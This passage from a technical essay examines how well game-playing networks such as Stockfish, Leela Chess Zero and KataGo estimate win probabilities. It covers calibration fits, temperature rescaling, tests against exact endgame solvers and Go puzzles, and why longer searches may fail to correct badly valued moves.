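The network's errors also persist from move to move. In his thread on winrates, Spight compared two analyses of one game with ELF's network, one using 100,000 rollouts and the other 200,000. If the differences between them had been independent from one position to the next, they would have crossed their median about 68 times over the game, but they crossed it only 50 times. When the shorter search rated one position too high compared with the longer one, it tended to rate the next one too high as well. Another contributor, mitsun, pointed out that the textbook variance of an estimated win rate, p(1 − p)/N,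 does not apply when N is the number of playouts, because the playouts are probably highly correlated. A tester can avoid the correlation between positions by taking one position per game, or allow for it by calculating the uncertainty from variation between whole games.

Even a sample of 3,000 independent positions without a win only puts an upper limit on the average win rate for positions of that kind. If a rare class makes up 1 in 10,000 such positions, the sample has a 74% chance of containing no examples of it. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 positions, or 3 million if the class makes up one in a million. A single surprising win might also result from an ordinary mistake by the loser, so a tester has to examine the position to find out whether it belongs to a class.

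### What developers have measured

The best-documented calibration of a game program may be Stockfish's win-draw-loss model. Its documentation, the Stockfish FAQ, defines an evaluation of +1.0 as a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. These chances apply to games between two copies of Stockfish, each with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The instructions in Stockfish's *WDL model* describe how the developers obtain them. A script reads the program's test games and counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurs, and a second script fits curves to the counts:

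W = 1/(1 + exp((a − x)/b)), L = 1/(1 + exp((a + x)/b)), D = 1 − W − L.

Here x is the score from Stockfish's search in internal units. The parameter a is the score at which the engine wins half its games, and b sets how gradually its chance of winning changes with x. Both parameters depend on the material left on the board, which is counted as 78 at the start of a game.

The latest refit, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used 109,147,283 positions from 2,046,412 games. With about 53 positions per game, there are far fewer independent results than positions. At a material count of 58, a fell from 385 to 304 and b is now 61. At x = 0 the model gives a 98.7% chance of a draw. Counting draws as half, V falls to 0.1 at a displayed score of about −1.3, to 0.01 at −1.8 and to 0.001 at −2.2. The model therefore predicts an almost certain loss at −2.2 when Stockfish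 plays itself, though a chess player might regard that score as a serious disadvantage rather than a lost position.

The drop in a from 385 to 304 shows how quickly a calibration can go out of date. The previous refit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), came only eight months earlier and had moved a from 377 to 385 using 3.1 million games. If b had also been 61 then, that earlier model would have shown a 21% chance of winning for positions that the engine now wins half the time.

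These records give little evidence of how well the curves fit at the extremes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (2021) covers a refit to 10 million games after Stockfish adopted its neural evaluator. The developers call the fit "quite good" but give no calibration error. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* describes a later change that left out positions with a material count below 17 because they made the fit worse for positions with more material. That excludes many of the simple endgames for which tablebases give the true result. The model also converts scores from a search, so it does not test the raw network. Because it sorts positions only by score and material, any rare class with the same score and material as ordinary positions receives the same probability.

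When the feature was new, a contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* pointed out that the probability of a win depends on the collection of positions used and on which characteristics of a position one includes. There is no obvious place to stop adding characteristics.

Measurements for human players show how much calibration depends on the choice of games. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* compares Stockfish's scores with results from about 4,500 recent games, keeping those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the two were within 50 points of each other. It finds that the chess site Lichess's conversion from engine scores to expected scores fits weaker players. A one-pawn advantage gives an expected score of 0.59 on Lichess's curve and 0.75 in Stockfish's self-play model.

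In *Value Function for a more accurate representation of the game situation* (2021), Ogawa and Ikeda trained a shogi value function that takes the players' ratings as an input. To test it, they had a program with a limited search depth play on from selected positions. The results were closer to their function's predictions than to those of a strong program. This method directly tests calibration for weaker play, and the tester can collect as many results from a position as there is computing time for.

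No published reliability diagram appears to compare a Go network's values with its own self-play results. The evidence is mainly average errors and checks on a few chosen positions, such as the ELF matches that Uberdude reported. Wu and colleagues go beyond an average by measuring how many predicted margins in the 7.5-komi games were within 7 points of the final margin. The share rose from 45% at the start of a game to about 92% near the end. The remaining 8% were further off, partly because of mistakes by the human players. The self-play games that every AlphaZero-style program produces would supply the data for a proper diagram.

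### Temperature rescaling

A network like C, which is right 80% of the time but always claims 99%, is easy to correct. Temperature rescaling first converts each value to log odds, ln(V/(1 − V)), then divides by a constant T and converts back:

V_T = 1/(1 + exp(−(1/T) ln(V/(1 − V)))).

A T above 1 moves all values toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. The usual choice is the T with the lowest log loss on games the network was not trained on. With T = 3.3, C's 0.99 becomes 0.8 and its 0.01 becomes 0.2, so C turns into B.

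Hiraoka (2024), in *囲碁対局における推定勝率のキャリブレーション*, applied this idea to KataGo to estimate what its 80% would be in a game between humans. Go broadcasts now often show a program's winrate, and Hiraoka worries that this makes a game look decided when the result is still open between human players. The correction rescales the winrate with a temperature that depends on the entropy of KataGo's ownership predictions, a measure of how unsettled the board is. The corrected values matched the results of human games better than earlier methods did. Because the correction varies with the state of the board, it is also a simple form of calibration by group.

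Leela Chess Zero adjusts its predictions for a similar reason. Its network has predicted separate chances of a win, draw and loss since 2019, and Lc0 (2023) describes a setting that widens or narrows this distribution to suit the players' strength. The user supplies the players' Elo ratings and the network's predicted draw rate for the starting position (about 58% for strong networks of the time). For slower games, the developers suggest adding 50 Elo for each doubling of thinking time. They warn that the setting does not weaken the search, which will still find tactics that the players would miss.

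Rescaling cannot separate positions that have the same value. In the example with the hidden class, the best single replacement for 0.01 is the bin's observed rate, 0.0188, which corresponds to T = 1.16. This reduces the bin's contribution to the ECE to zero but removes only 0.0003 of the 0.0038 extra log loss. The rare positions get a value of 0.0188, although the player wins 90% of them.

A larger T would lift them out of the range of large misjudgements, but it would make the other values less accurate. With T = 2.1, the value rises from 0.01 to 0.1 for all 101,000 positions. The bin's contribution to the ECE then grows from 0.00089 to 0.0082, and its extra Brier score from 0.0008 to 0.0015. Fewer positions fall below the threshold, but the network is no better at telling won positions from lost ones. No positive temperature can move a value across 0.5, even one that varies with the board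 as Hiraoka's does, so if KataGo gives a won position 0.01, the rescaled value will still favour the wrong player.

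## Errors measured against exact solutions

Calibration tests depend on the results of games between fallible players. An exact solver gives a position's result under perfect play, so a tester can decide whether V = 0.01 is badly wrong without using any games. Such solvers exist only for small games and for special positions in large ones. Most published work uses them to check a program's moves and contains much less about its values.

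### Where exact results come from

An exact solver classifies a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. In games with draws, a position is drawn if the player has no winning move but at least one drawing move. The rules of the game determine the results of finished positions, so a program can start there and work backwards.

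Small Chomp positions can be solved by hand. Two players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular chocolate bar, and each choice removes that square together with everything above it and to its right. The bottom left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. A player who faces only the poisoned square has lost. A strip of two squares is a win for the player to move, who can leave just the poisoned one. An L-shape of three squares is a loss, because removing either arm leaves the opponent a strip of two. The full 2 by 2 bar is a win, because the player can take the corner opposite the poison and leave the L-shape. A 10 by 10 bar has fewer than 185,000 possible shapes, so a computer can label each one as a win or a loss in the same way. Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. Such games are hard for networks because a small change of shape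 can reverse the result.

Chess as a whole is far too large to solve exactly, but endings with few pieces can be solved. Captures reduce the number of pieces, so a table for four pieces can build on the tables for three. Public endgame tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces. Many also record the distance to mate, which is the number of plies (moves by one player) until mate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. The ending of king, queen and rook against king and queen has about 122 million legal positions, counting mirror images as one, and its longest win takes 131 plies.

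Go offers no such tables, as Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out, because the game does not become simpler as it goes on. Their group at the University of Alberta uses a solver that Martin Müller built for Go endgames that split into independent parts. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, explains how it works. The program first identifies stones that the opponent cannot capture and territory in which the opponent cannot live. What remains falls into separate regions, and the program searches each region on its own. It has to consider several moves in a row by the same player, since the opponent may be playing elsewhere on the board. It then scores the finished local positions and works backwards to a value for each earlier one:

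C(p) = {C(b₁), …, C(bₙ) | C(w₁), …, C(wₘ)}.

The b's are the positions Black can reach from p with one local move, and the w's are those White can reach. This value, which comes from combinatorial game theory, is a structured record of what each side gains by moving first, so it contains more than a single number of points. The program uses it to calculate each move's incentive, which is the improvement the move makes. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, that move is optimal and the program can stop searching. If the best incentives cannot be ranked against each other, the program runs an ordinary minimax search over the few moves that remain.

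One of the puzzles has 29 regions. If each region had only ten local positions, the whole board would have 10²⁹ combinations, but the solver would need to examine just 290 local positions before comparing moves. The solver can handle puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses existing solvers for Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex. Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10¹² positions. Its solver uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines which cannot affect the answer, and solves any position in less than a second. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The 7 by 7 version has roughly 10²² positions, and its solver has to recognise connections that the opponent can no longer break. The Hex solver gives only the winner, while the Connect Four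 solver also gives the number of moves left until the end of the game.

A third kind of test uses artificial games whose true values are known without solving them. Boige and colleagues generate these games from the top down. They give the starting position a true value v and give one randomly chosen successor the value −v from the opponent's side. They draw the other successors' values so that none is better for the player to move, and repeat the process at every level.

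### Wrong moves and wrong values

With a solver, a tester can measure two different errors. A move error is a move that throws away part of the true result, such as a win that becomes a draw. A value error is the distance between V and the true result. Boige and colleagues define both on a scale from −1 to 1, with V* for the true value:

Value error: the average of |V*(s) − V(s)| over the test positions s.

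Regret: the average of V*(s) − [R(s, a) − γV*(s′)].

Here a is the chosen move, s′ the position it leads to, R the reward if the game ends there, and γ a discount factor, which can be set to 1. V*(s′) has a minus sign because it is the value of s′ to the opponent. A move has a regret of 0 if it keeps the result, 1 if it turns a win into a draw, and 2 if it turns a win into a loss.

A network can make a large misjudgement without causing the program to choose a wrong move, and vice versa. Suppose a position has one winning move and three losing ones. If the network values the winning move at 0.05 and the others at 0.01, the program will choose the winning move, although 0.05 is a large misjudgement. If the network values all four between 0.58 and 0.60, it makes no large misjudgement, but the program may well choose a losing move.

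Move errors are easier to count, and researchers counted them long before AlphaZero. John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, an African board game in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits, and in 2002 they used the solution to check two of the best programs of the time. According to Husna, Marvin had played a correct move in 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%. This surprised people who had thought both programs nearly perfect, because strong results against other fallible players had hidden the errors.

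### Leela Chess Zero in simple endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran a weak and a strong Leela Chess Zero network on nine endings with three or four pieces. The weak network came from early in training, after 60 updates, and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong network was the best of its series up to May 2021 and had a rating of 3062. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The study used every won or drawn position in which the available moves lead to at least two different results, because no move can be a mistake in the others.

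In her master's thesis, Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives the counts of mistakes for searches of up to 1,600 visits and adds a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. There she tested only the strong network, on a random 1% of the positions. Pooling her counts gives these shares of mistakes:

| Positions tested | Network | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
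|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (54,031) | weak | 1.05% | 0.024% | 0 | 0 |
| Three pieces (54,031) | strong | 0.009% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces (20,633,233) | weak | 9.99% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Four pieces (20,633,233) | strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces (830,716) | strong | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

Training and search both greatly reduce mistakes. In the four-piece endings, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search and 89 with 1,600 visits. The weak network with 1,600 visits still made 79,991, more than the strong one without search. Because these tests cover every eligible position, the four-piece figures are exact for those endings and those two networks, with no sampling error.

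The rise from four pieces to five is harder to interpret because Haque chose the five-piece ending partly for its difficulty. In most of the four-piece endings, Leela made mistakes more often in won positions than in drawn ones, but in the five-piece ending the raw network spoiled 5.2% of draws and 1.1% of wins.

The length of a win does not reliably predict how difficult it is for the raw network. The network made mistakes most often at distances to mate that few positions in an ending have, even when those distances were short. A search of 400 visits removed most of the mistakes close to mate. Haque also examined the longest win in the five-piece ending, 131 plies from mate. The policy ranked a winning move first, that move also had the highest value, and the search never switched to another move.

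In these figures, a move that keeps the win counts as correct even if it makes no progress, so a program could avoid every mistake and never give mate. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues do not say how often Leela would let a win become a draw this way.

### When the value misleads the search

The tables of mistakes do not include value errors, but Haque and colleagues give the network's values in a few positions. These values, converted to the scale from 0 to 1, show how a wrong value can lead to a mistake even when the policy is right.

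In one pawn ending, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, 0.356 to 0.348, but the network valued the two resulting positions at 0.55 and 0.57, both close to a draw. Up to 1,600 visits, the search chose the king move. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and on the eighth move White's queen gives a check that forces the black king aside and wins the queen behind it. The network values the position after that check at 0.997. The search began to reach such positions after about 2,200 visits and switched to the winning move at 2,700.

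In a rook ending, the network valued a drawn position as if it were a win. It gave 0.96 to the position after a drawing king move, and 0.93 and 0.69 to the positions after two winning king moves. The policy also favoured the drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 visits to switch away from it.

Values can also correct a policy. In an ending with queens, the policy ranked a drawing move just above a winning one, but the network valued the drawing move at 0.50 and the winning move at 0.67, so the search chose correctly after a few visits. Haque concludes that the policy matters less as visits accumulate, because the average value comes to dominate the selection rule. In one five-piece position, the search chose a winning move for its first 36 visits, then drawing moves until about 80,000 visits, when it switched to a different winning move.

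None of the won positions in these examples has a value below 0.55. The network confused wins with draws but never rated a won position as lost, so none of the cases is a large misjudgement. But a handful of examples chosen for their moves cannot show how rare such misjudgements are among 20 million positions. Haque and colleagues list a closer study of the value head's accuracy as future work.

### Leela and Stockfish without search

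In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines on 17 endings, sampling 1% of the positions in those with five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish.

The overall lead does not hold for both four-piece and five-piece endings. Adding up the paper's counts for won positions gives mistake rates of 0.93% for Leela and 1.57% for Stockfish with four pieces. With five pieces, Stockfish does better, at 1.40% against Leela's 1.66%. In every five-piece ending studied, Black has a single pawn against two stronger white pieces, so the result may depend more on that imbalance than on the number of pieces.

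Some of the mistakes occur in positions with a feature that any chess player would recognise, an immediate chance to capture a pawn. In the ending of king, queen and rook against king and pawn, White could capture the pawn at once in 87% of the 2,388 positions where Stockfish made a mistake, compared with 57.5% of the won positions it handled correctly. Its overall error rate in that ending was only 0.26%, one of its lowest, which gave no reason to suspect a weakness in such simple positions.

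The comparison between the engines does not isolate the quality of their networks. Stockfish's network produces a score but no policy, so the two engines choose moves differently when they play without search. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed. Haque notes that at reduced skill levels Stockfish picks weaker moves with a certain probability. If the rating option works the same way, some of Stockfish's mistakes come from the setting rather than the network. With 400 visits, both engines improved greatly in the four endings that Sadmine and colleagues retested, and the gap between them narrowed.

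### KataGo on Go endgame puzzles

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) starts with 22 Go puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves next and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second version of each puzzle has the same endgame values but also the clearer boundaries between regions that the solver needs. To get more positions, Husna and Müller let the solver play out nine of these modified puzzles and kept the position after every move, which gave 126 positions. Simplified versions of the puzzle with 29 regions gave another 371.

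They tested a small, weak KataGo network and one of the strongest available in October 2022. A move was correct if it kept the best possible result. The figures are averages over five runs, because KataGo does not always choose the same move:

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
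| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 positions from the simplified puzzle | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The high rates at the bottom of the table are partly due to easier positions. Most of the 22 puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while many of the added positions have between four and ten. The stakes in the endgame also shrink as the solver plays a puzzle out.

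More search did not always help. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved slowly, to about 60% on the puzzles, while the strong network improved at first and then got worse. This decline may be partly chance, because each of the 22 puzzles changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. But if a program evaluated these positions correctly, its results would not fluctuate this much after 100,000 visits.

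The researchers also had KataGo play complete games against the solver. Playing White from 120 winning positions in the perfect games, KataGo won 109, or 90.8%. (The search used 100 visits per move according to the thesis and 500 according to the paper.) It won all 333 games that began from the simplified puzzle. A high success rate per move can still lead to many lost games, because a player who keeps the win with probability 0.983 at each move has only a 0.90 chance of still having it after six moves. The 120 starting positions come from only nine puzzles, so one misjudged region could account for several of the 11 losses.

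Husna and Müller trace some of the mistakes to long corridors, narrow strips of open territory in which several moves have nearly the same value. KataGo often chose a simple capture over a corridor move worth slightly more. A stricter test shows that the network does not rank such moves well even when it wins. In the perfect games that have a single best incentive, the strong policy chose a move with that incentive 82.4% of the time and a result-preserving move 92.6% of the time. KataGo's training rewards winning far more than winning efficiently, so this gap does little harm until only the best move preserves the result.

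### Problem C.3

Puzzle C.3, one of the 22 original puzzles, shows a value error that search does not correct. White's only winning move is K1. According to the slides of Haque and colleagues, the strong network's policy gave K1 a probability of 10%, lower than it gave three losing moves, J13 (35%), E5 (17%) and F11 (11%).

Husna extended the search beyond 200,000 visits and recorded each move's winrate. J13 had a high prior but soon fell behind. K1 rose for a while and then dropped. F11 began with a low prior but gradually overtook the other moves, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to it. KataGo chose each of the three losing moves at some search length, but never K1.

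In C.3, the winrates for all four moves stayed below 0.4, and the slides show them at around 0.30 to 0.34. White wins with K1 and loses with the other three moves, so the true value is 1 for K1 and 0 for the others. If every move is valued at 0.32, the error is 0.68 for K1, with a log loss of 1.14, and 0.32 for each losing move. C.3 does not meet the definition of a large misjudgement, because 0.32 is more than three times the limit. The error for K1 is about the same as the error AlphaGo's estimate would have had after its losing reply to Lee Sedol's wedge.

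The error is tiny in points, however. On a curve like SAI's with β = 1, a shift of 0.75 points would raise the value from 0.32 to 0.5. White wins by only half a point, so a one-point slip reverses the result. A network can therefore predict the score of C.3 almost perfectly and still favour the wrong player. So C.3 is unlikely to show whether KataGo misjudges large groups.

In the modified version of C.11, the puzzle with 29 regions, KataGo instead valued the position roughly correctly but chose the wrong move. White can win with any of four moves, and KataGo correctly gave White high winrates, but it also gave high winrates to losing moves. After about 1,600 visits it began to choose P9, which wins, but with longer searches it switched to C5, which loses. Black has a won position after C5, yet KataGo still favours White. Husna and Müller describe the winrates as high without giving figures.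 If White's winrate after C5 is above 0.9, Black's is below 0.1 and KataGo's evaluation is a large misjudgement.

### Value errors in Connect Four and Hex

Boige and colleagues measure value error directly. They compare AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, an older method that trains only a value function and uses no tree search during training. The methods differ mainly in their labels. AlphaZero uses the results of self-play games. Approximate value iteration looks one move ahead, evaluates every successor with the current network and uses the best outcome as the label:

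y(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − γV(s′)].

In the earlier example, Black wins only by playing four exact moves. If the program finds them all in 10% of self-play games, AlphaZero's labels for the starting position average 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. With value iteration, the label for the position before the last exact move becomes 1 as soon as the network evaluates the position after that move as a win. The correct value can then pass back to the earlier positions over further rounds of training, but only if the training games visit those positions and the network distinguishes them from others. To widen the range of positions, the program plays a random move 30% of the time in Connect Four and Hex.

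The researchers trained 20 networks with value iteration for each game. They trained five AlphaZero networks at each of five search limits, from 32 to 512 visits, with the same number of training examples. They tested the networks on 1,500 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions from random play. Value iteration had a lower average value error in both games. AlphaZero's error fell when its training games used more search, but it was still higher at 512 visits. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give their numerical values.

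The only table of results covers games between a program trained by value iteration, which looked one move ahead, and AlphaZero, which searched 512 visits per move. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game), the value-iteration program scored −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four and 0.38 ± 0.09 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. The researchers also replaced the values in AlphaZero's search with those of the value-iteration program, leaving the policy unchanged. The search then lost or spoiled fewer games against the solver at every visit limit, which suggests that the more accurate values are also more useful.

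These results are evidence that part of AlphaZero's value error comes from how it labels positions. They are weaker evidence about the best game programs, because the networks used for the solved games are small and lack the convolutional layers that suit a board, and nobody has repeated the comparison in chess or on a full-sized Go board. A separately developed AlphaZero program for Connect Four performed about as well as the researchers' own, so their baseline was not unusually weak.

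An average error also does not show whether a network makes large misjudgements. On the scale from −1 to 1, a network could have a mean error of 0.1 because every value is off by 0.1, or because 5% of its values are off by 2 and the rest are exact. Only the second network evaluates won positions as lost. The distribution of the errors distinguishes the two cases.

### Values of winning and losing moves

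Husna and Müller suggest recording KataGo's winrates separately for winning and losing moves, which would supply this distribution, but they did not carry out the measurement. With perfect values, every winning move would have a winrate of 1 and every losing move a winrate of 0. If both kinds have similar winrates, KataGo evaluates the position poorly.

To run the test, one would make every legal move from each solved position and record the value U of the resulting position for the player who just moved. The solver then sorts the moves into winning and losing ones. In chess, drawing moves would form a third group.

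Large misjudgements appear at both extremes. A winning move with U below 0.1 is one, and so is a losing move with U above 0.9, since the opponent is then winning. A second figure could measure how well the network separates the two groups:

A = P(U of a winning move > U of a losing move), with ties counting as half.

Both moves should come from the same position, since the program has to choose between them. A is 1 if the network always ranks winning moves higher and 0.5 if its values do not distinguish them from losing moves. In the earlier example, the network that gives 0.05 to the winning move and 0.01 to the losing ones has A = 1 but still makes a large misjudgement. In C.3, where all the winrates are close to 0.32, there is no large misjudgement among the four moves Husna tracked, but also almost no separation.

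In an ordinary search, the winrates of different moves are based on very different numbers of visits, as in C.3, where F11 received nearly all of them. Searching each resulting position separately with the same limit would be fairer. Positions with many legal moves would also dominate the result if all moves were simply pooled, so each position, and ideally each puzzle, should carry equal weight.

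Chess tablebases would allow the same test on a much larger scale. Haque's data already mark every move in more than 20 million positions as winning, drawing or losing. Running the value head on the positions after those moves would show exactly how often it gives the true result a probability below 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 in those endings, without the sampling problems that affect calibration tests. None of the studies described here reports such counts, even for fully solved endings.

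### Solvable positions are unusual

The result of even a complete count can depend considerably on which positions it covers. In the tests by Husna and Müller, the strong KataGo network without search found a correct move in 99.6% of the positions from the simplified puzzle but in only 58.2% of the original puzzles.

Tablebases contain every legal arrangement of a few pieces, including many that would not arise in sensible play. A network may have had little training on these positions, and players in real games would often have resigned before reaching them, so error rates on them could be higher than in ordinary play. The rates could also be lower, because a middlegame has many more pieces and far longer plans, and Leela did make mistakes more often in the harder five-piece ending than in the four-piece ones.

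Berlekamp and Wolfe composed the Go puzzles so that the result depends on very small differences, which makes them useful for exposing wrong moves. But Müller's solver works only after it has proved the surrounding stones safe and divided the rest of the board into small regions, so it cannot handle a position in which the life or death of a large group is still undecided.

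## Judging positions that nobody has solved

No solver can give the true result for most positions in Go and chess, so a tester who suspects a large misjudgement needs a substitute for it. The usual substitutes are a longer search with the same network, games played from the position, another network's evaluation, human analysis, and the network's own values later in the same line of play. Any of these can be wrong, and some tend to be wrong on the same positions as the network being tested.

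### A longer search with the same network

The easiest substitute for a position's true value is the result of a longer search. This assumes that the network's values are more accurate for positions a few moves later, and that the search reaches those positions.

In his 2018 thread, Spight first suggested repeating a search with the same settings. If winrates after 10,000 playouts differ from their mean by 2.1 points on average, a gap of 1.4 points between two moves is weak evidence that one is better. He warned that repetition shows only how consistent the estimates are, and that they can be "precise, but still wrong". He compared searches of different lengths to learn about the estimates' accuracy.

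Spight used the two analyses of one game mentioned earlier, which another forum member, Ales Cieply, had made with Leela Elf (ELF's network running in Leela Zero's search program) at settings of 100,000 and 200,000 rollouts. He took the difference between the two winrates for a position as an estimate of the shorter search's error. This difference was 3 percentage points or more in 11 of 137 positions, or 8%. He therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, ignoring possible errors of less than 3 percentage points at the 100,000 setting. He stressed that this rule came from one game, one program and one setting.

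The differences also persisted from move to move. They crossed their median only 50 times. If their signs were in random order, the expected number of crossings would be 68, with a standard deviation of about 5.8, and a shortfall this large would occur in about one game in a thousand. Spight traced the shortfall mainly to two stretches of the game. The shorter search rated Black lower than the longer one did for 13 positions starting at move 68, and higher for 12 positions starting at move 148. He suggested that each stretch contained some lasting feature of the board that the shorter search misjudged.

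Spight also took this persistence as evidence that the longer search was more accurate, but the signs would persist just as well if the longer search had misjudged a group and the shorter one had not. Longer searches can be wrong. In puzzle C.3, which Husna and Müller tested, KataGo still chose a losing move after 200,000 visits.

He also used successive moves in another way. When a program's first choice is played, the winrate should stay about the same, since the earlier estimate already relied on that move. In *This 'n' that*, he describes a case where the winrate shifted by 2 points as the playouts rose from 700 to 12,000, and concludes that the first estimate was off by at least 2 points. This holds only if the true value is at least as far from the first estimate as the later estimate is, which nobody can check. Without that assumption, the shift shows only that the two errors differ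 by 2 points.

Spight's figure of 3 points is a reasonable guide to how much ordinary winrates change when the search doubles, but it is of little use for judging errors of 90 points or more. If both searches give a won position a value of 0.02, the difference between them is zero, and the position appears to be accurately evaluated.

### How rarely the search visits a badly valued move

The selection rule shows why doubling a search may change nothing. Suppose the search favours a move with an average value of 0.6. The only winning move has a prior of 0.01, and the network values the position after it at 0.05 for the player who made it. With c = 1.1, the winning move gets its k-th visit once

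0.05 + 1.1 × 0.01 × √N / k > 0.6,

which means once N exceeds 2,500k². Its first visit comes after about 2,500 visits in total, its second after 10,000 and its twentieth after 1,000,000. The leading move has a small exploration term of its own, which delays these visits slightly. The winning move therefore gets about 1 visit in a search of 10,000 and about 19 in a search of 1,000,000.

This calculation simplifies a real search. It keeps both averages fixed, gives the winning move a value of 0.05 even before its first visit, and leaves out KataGo's term for the margin of victory. It also puts values on a scale from 0 to 1. On KataGo's scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the moves doubles to 1.1 and the winning move gets about half as many visits.

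Programs also differ in c. Růžička (2023), in *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gives the formula for CrazyAra, an open-source program for chess variants, in which c grows with the search:

c = 2.5 + ln((N + 19,653)/19,652).

| Total visits | Values from 0 to 1, c = 1.1 | Values from −1 to 1, c = 1.1 | Values from −1 to 1, CrazyAra's c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
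| 100,000 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 9 | 58 |

KataGo's *Releases* describe further departures from the simple rule. The program explores untried moves more readily when the moves it has tried turn out worse than expected. It combines different move orders that lead to the same position, so a rarely searched move can use results from elsewhere in the search. By default, it also searches a wider variety of first moves when a user analyses a position. These features can give the winning move more visits than the table shows, at least at the start of the search.

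Even a few visits are enough to correct the error if one of them returns a good value. Suppose that, near the millionth visit, the winning move has had 18 visits at 0.05 and the next one returns 0.95. The average rises only to 0.10, but the exploration term adds 0.55, so the selection rule picks the move again at once. If every later visit also returned 0.95, the average would pass 0.6 after 28 more visits. For the error to survive a million visits, the network must also undervalue the positions that the search reaches in the move's first 19 visits. That can easily happen if the win depends on a group that the network takes for dead, and the opponent's attempt to capture it fails only many moves later.

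The program may still play the wrong move after the average has changed. As moha points out, a program that chooses the most visited move can play a move it has already refuted, because the better move has too few visits to overtake it.

In AlphaZero-style training, a deeper search usually changes the choice to a move that was already a serious candidate. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* that when a deeper search produced a new best move, that move had been among the top three runners-up 79% of the time. A move with a prior of 0.01 will seldom be among them. A tester who suspects such a move is strong can bypass the selection rule by playing it on the board and starting a new search from the resulting position.

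### Playing the position out

When a game is played to the end, the rules determine the result instead of the network. A tester who judges a position by such games assumes that the players can carry out a winning plan if there is one, and that their mistakes do not favour one side.

There is good evidence for this method in backgammon. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (posted in 2025, but written much earlier) tested three very simple networks that used many simulated games to choose moves. It measured equity loss, the average expected score that a player gives up by its choice of move. The simulated games cut this loss at least fourfold in the best case. With this help, the weakest network, which received only the number of checkers at each location, came close to the 0.0120 loss of the much stronger program TD-Gammon without deeper search. The best of the three had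 a loss comparable to the 0.00843 of TD-Gammon searching one level deeper.

Playing a position out is more reliable in games with dice, because dice vary the games and limit how much depends on one exact sequence. Go and chess have no dice. In the earlier example of a win that requires four exact moves, the program wins only 10% of its games, so playing the position out would seem to confirm a value of 0.1 even though the position is a win.

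If the side valued at 0.05 wins 95 of 100 games, the value was a bad forecast of those games, and the tester can check the 95 wins for a better defence by the losing side. But if the side valued at 0.05 wins none, it may still have a winning plan that the program never tries.

Self-play can also hide an error because both players use the same network. If the network evaluates a dead group as alive, the defender adds no stones to save it and the attacker doesn't try to capture it. The group survives game after game, so the results agree with the wrong value.

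Some of the games can start with moves that the program would not normally choose. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes this for training, branching off from uncertain positions with the search's runner-up moves and combining the results of the variations into a less noisy value label. A tester could likewise start games with a suspected winning move, though the program would still have to find the moves that follow it.

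### Other networks and shared blind spots

A second network can expose an error only if its own errors fall on different positions. The two networks' values must also be comparable, and often they are not. Wu observed that ELF's value jumps to 95% after one small opening mistake, and he advised players to get used to the values of one network. A gap between 0.95 and 0.7 may therefore come from the networks' different scales. The disagreement is stronger evidence of an error if one network favours Black and the other White.

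A later generation of the same program is stronger, but it has learned from much the same kind of games. Programs from different developers can also be related, as Stockfish's evaluator is to Leela's network. Even separately trained programs can consistently get the same kind of move or position wrong. For example, several Go programs misjudge large cyclic groups in the same way.

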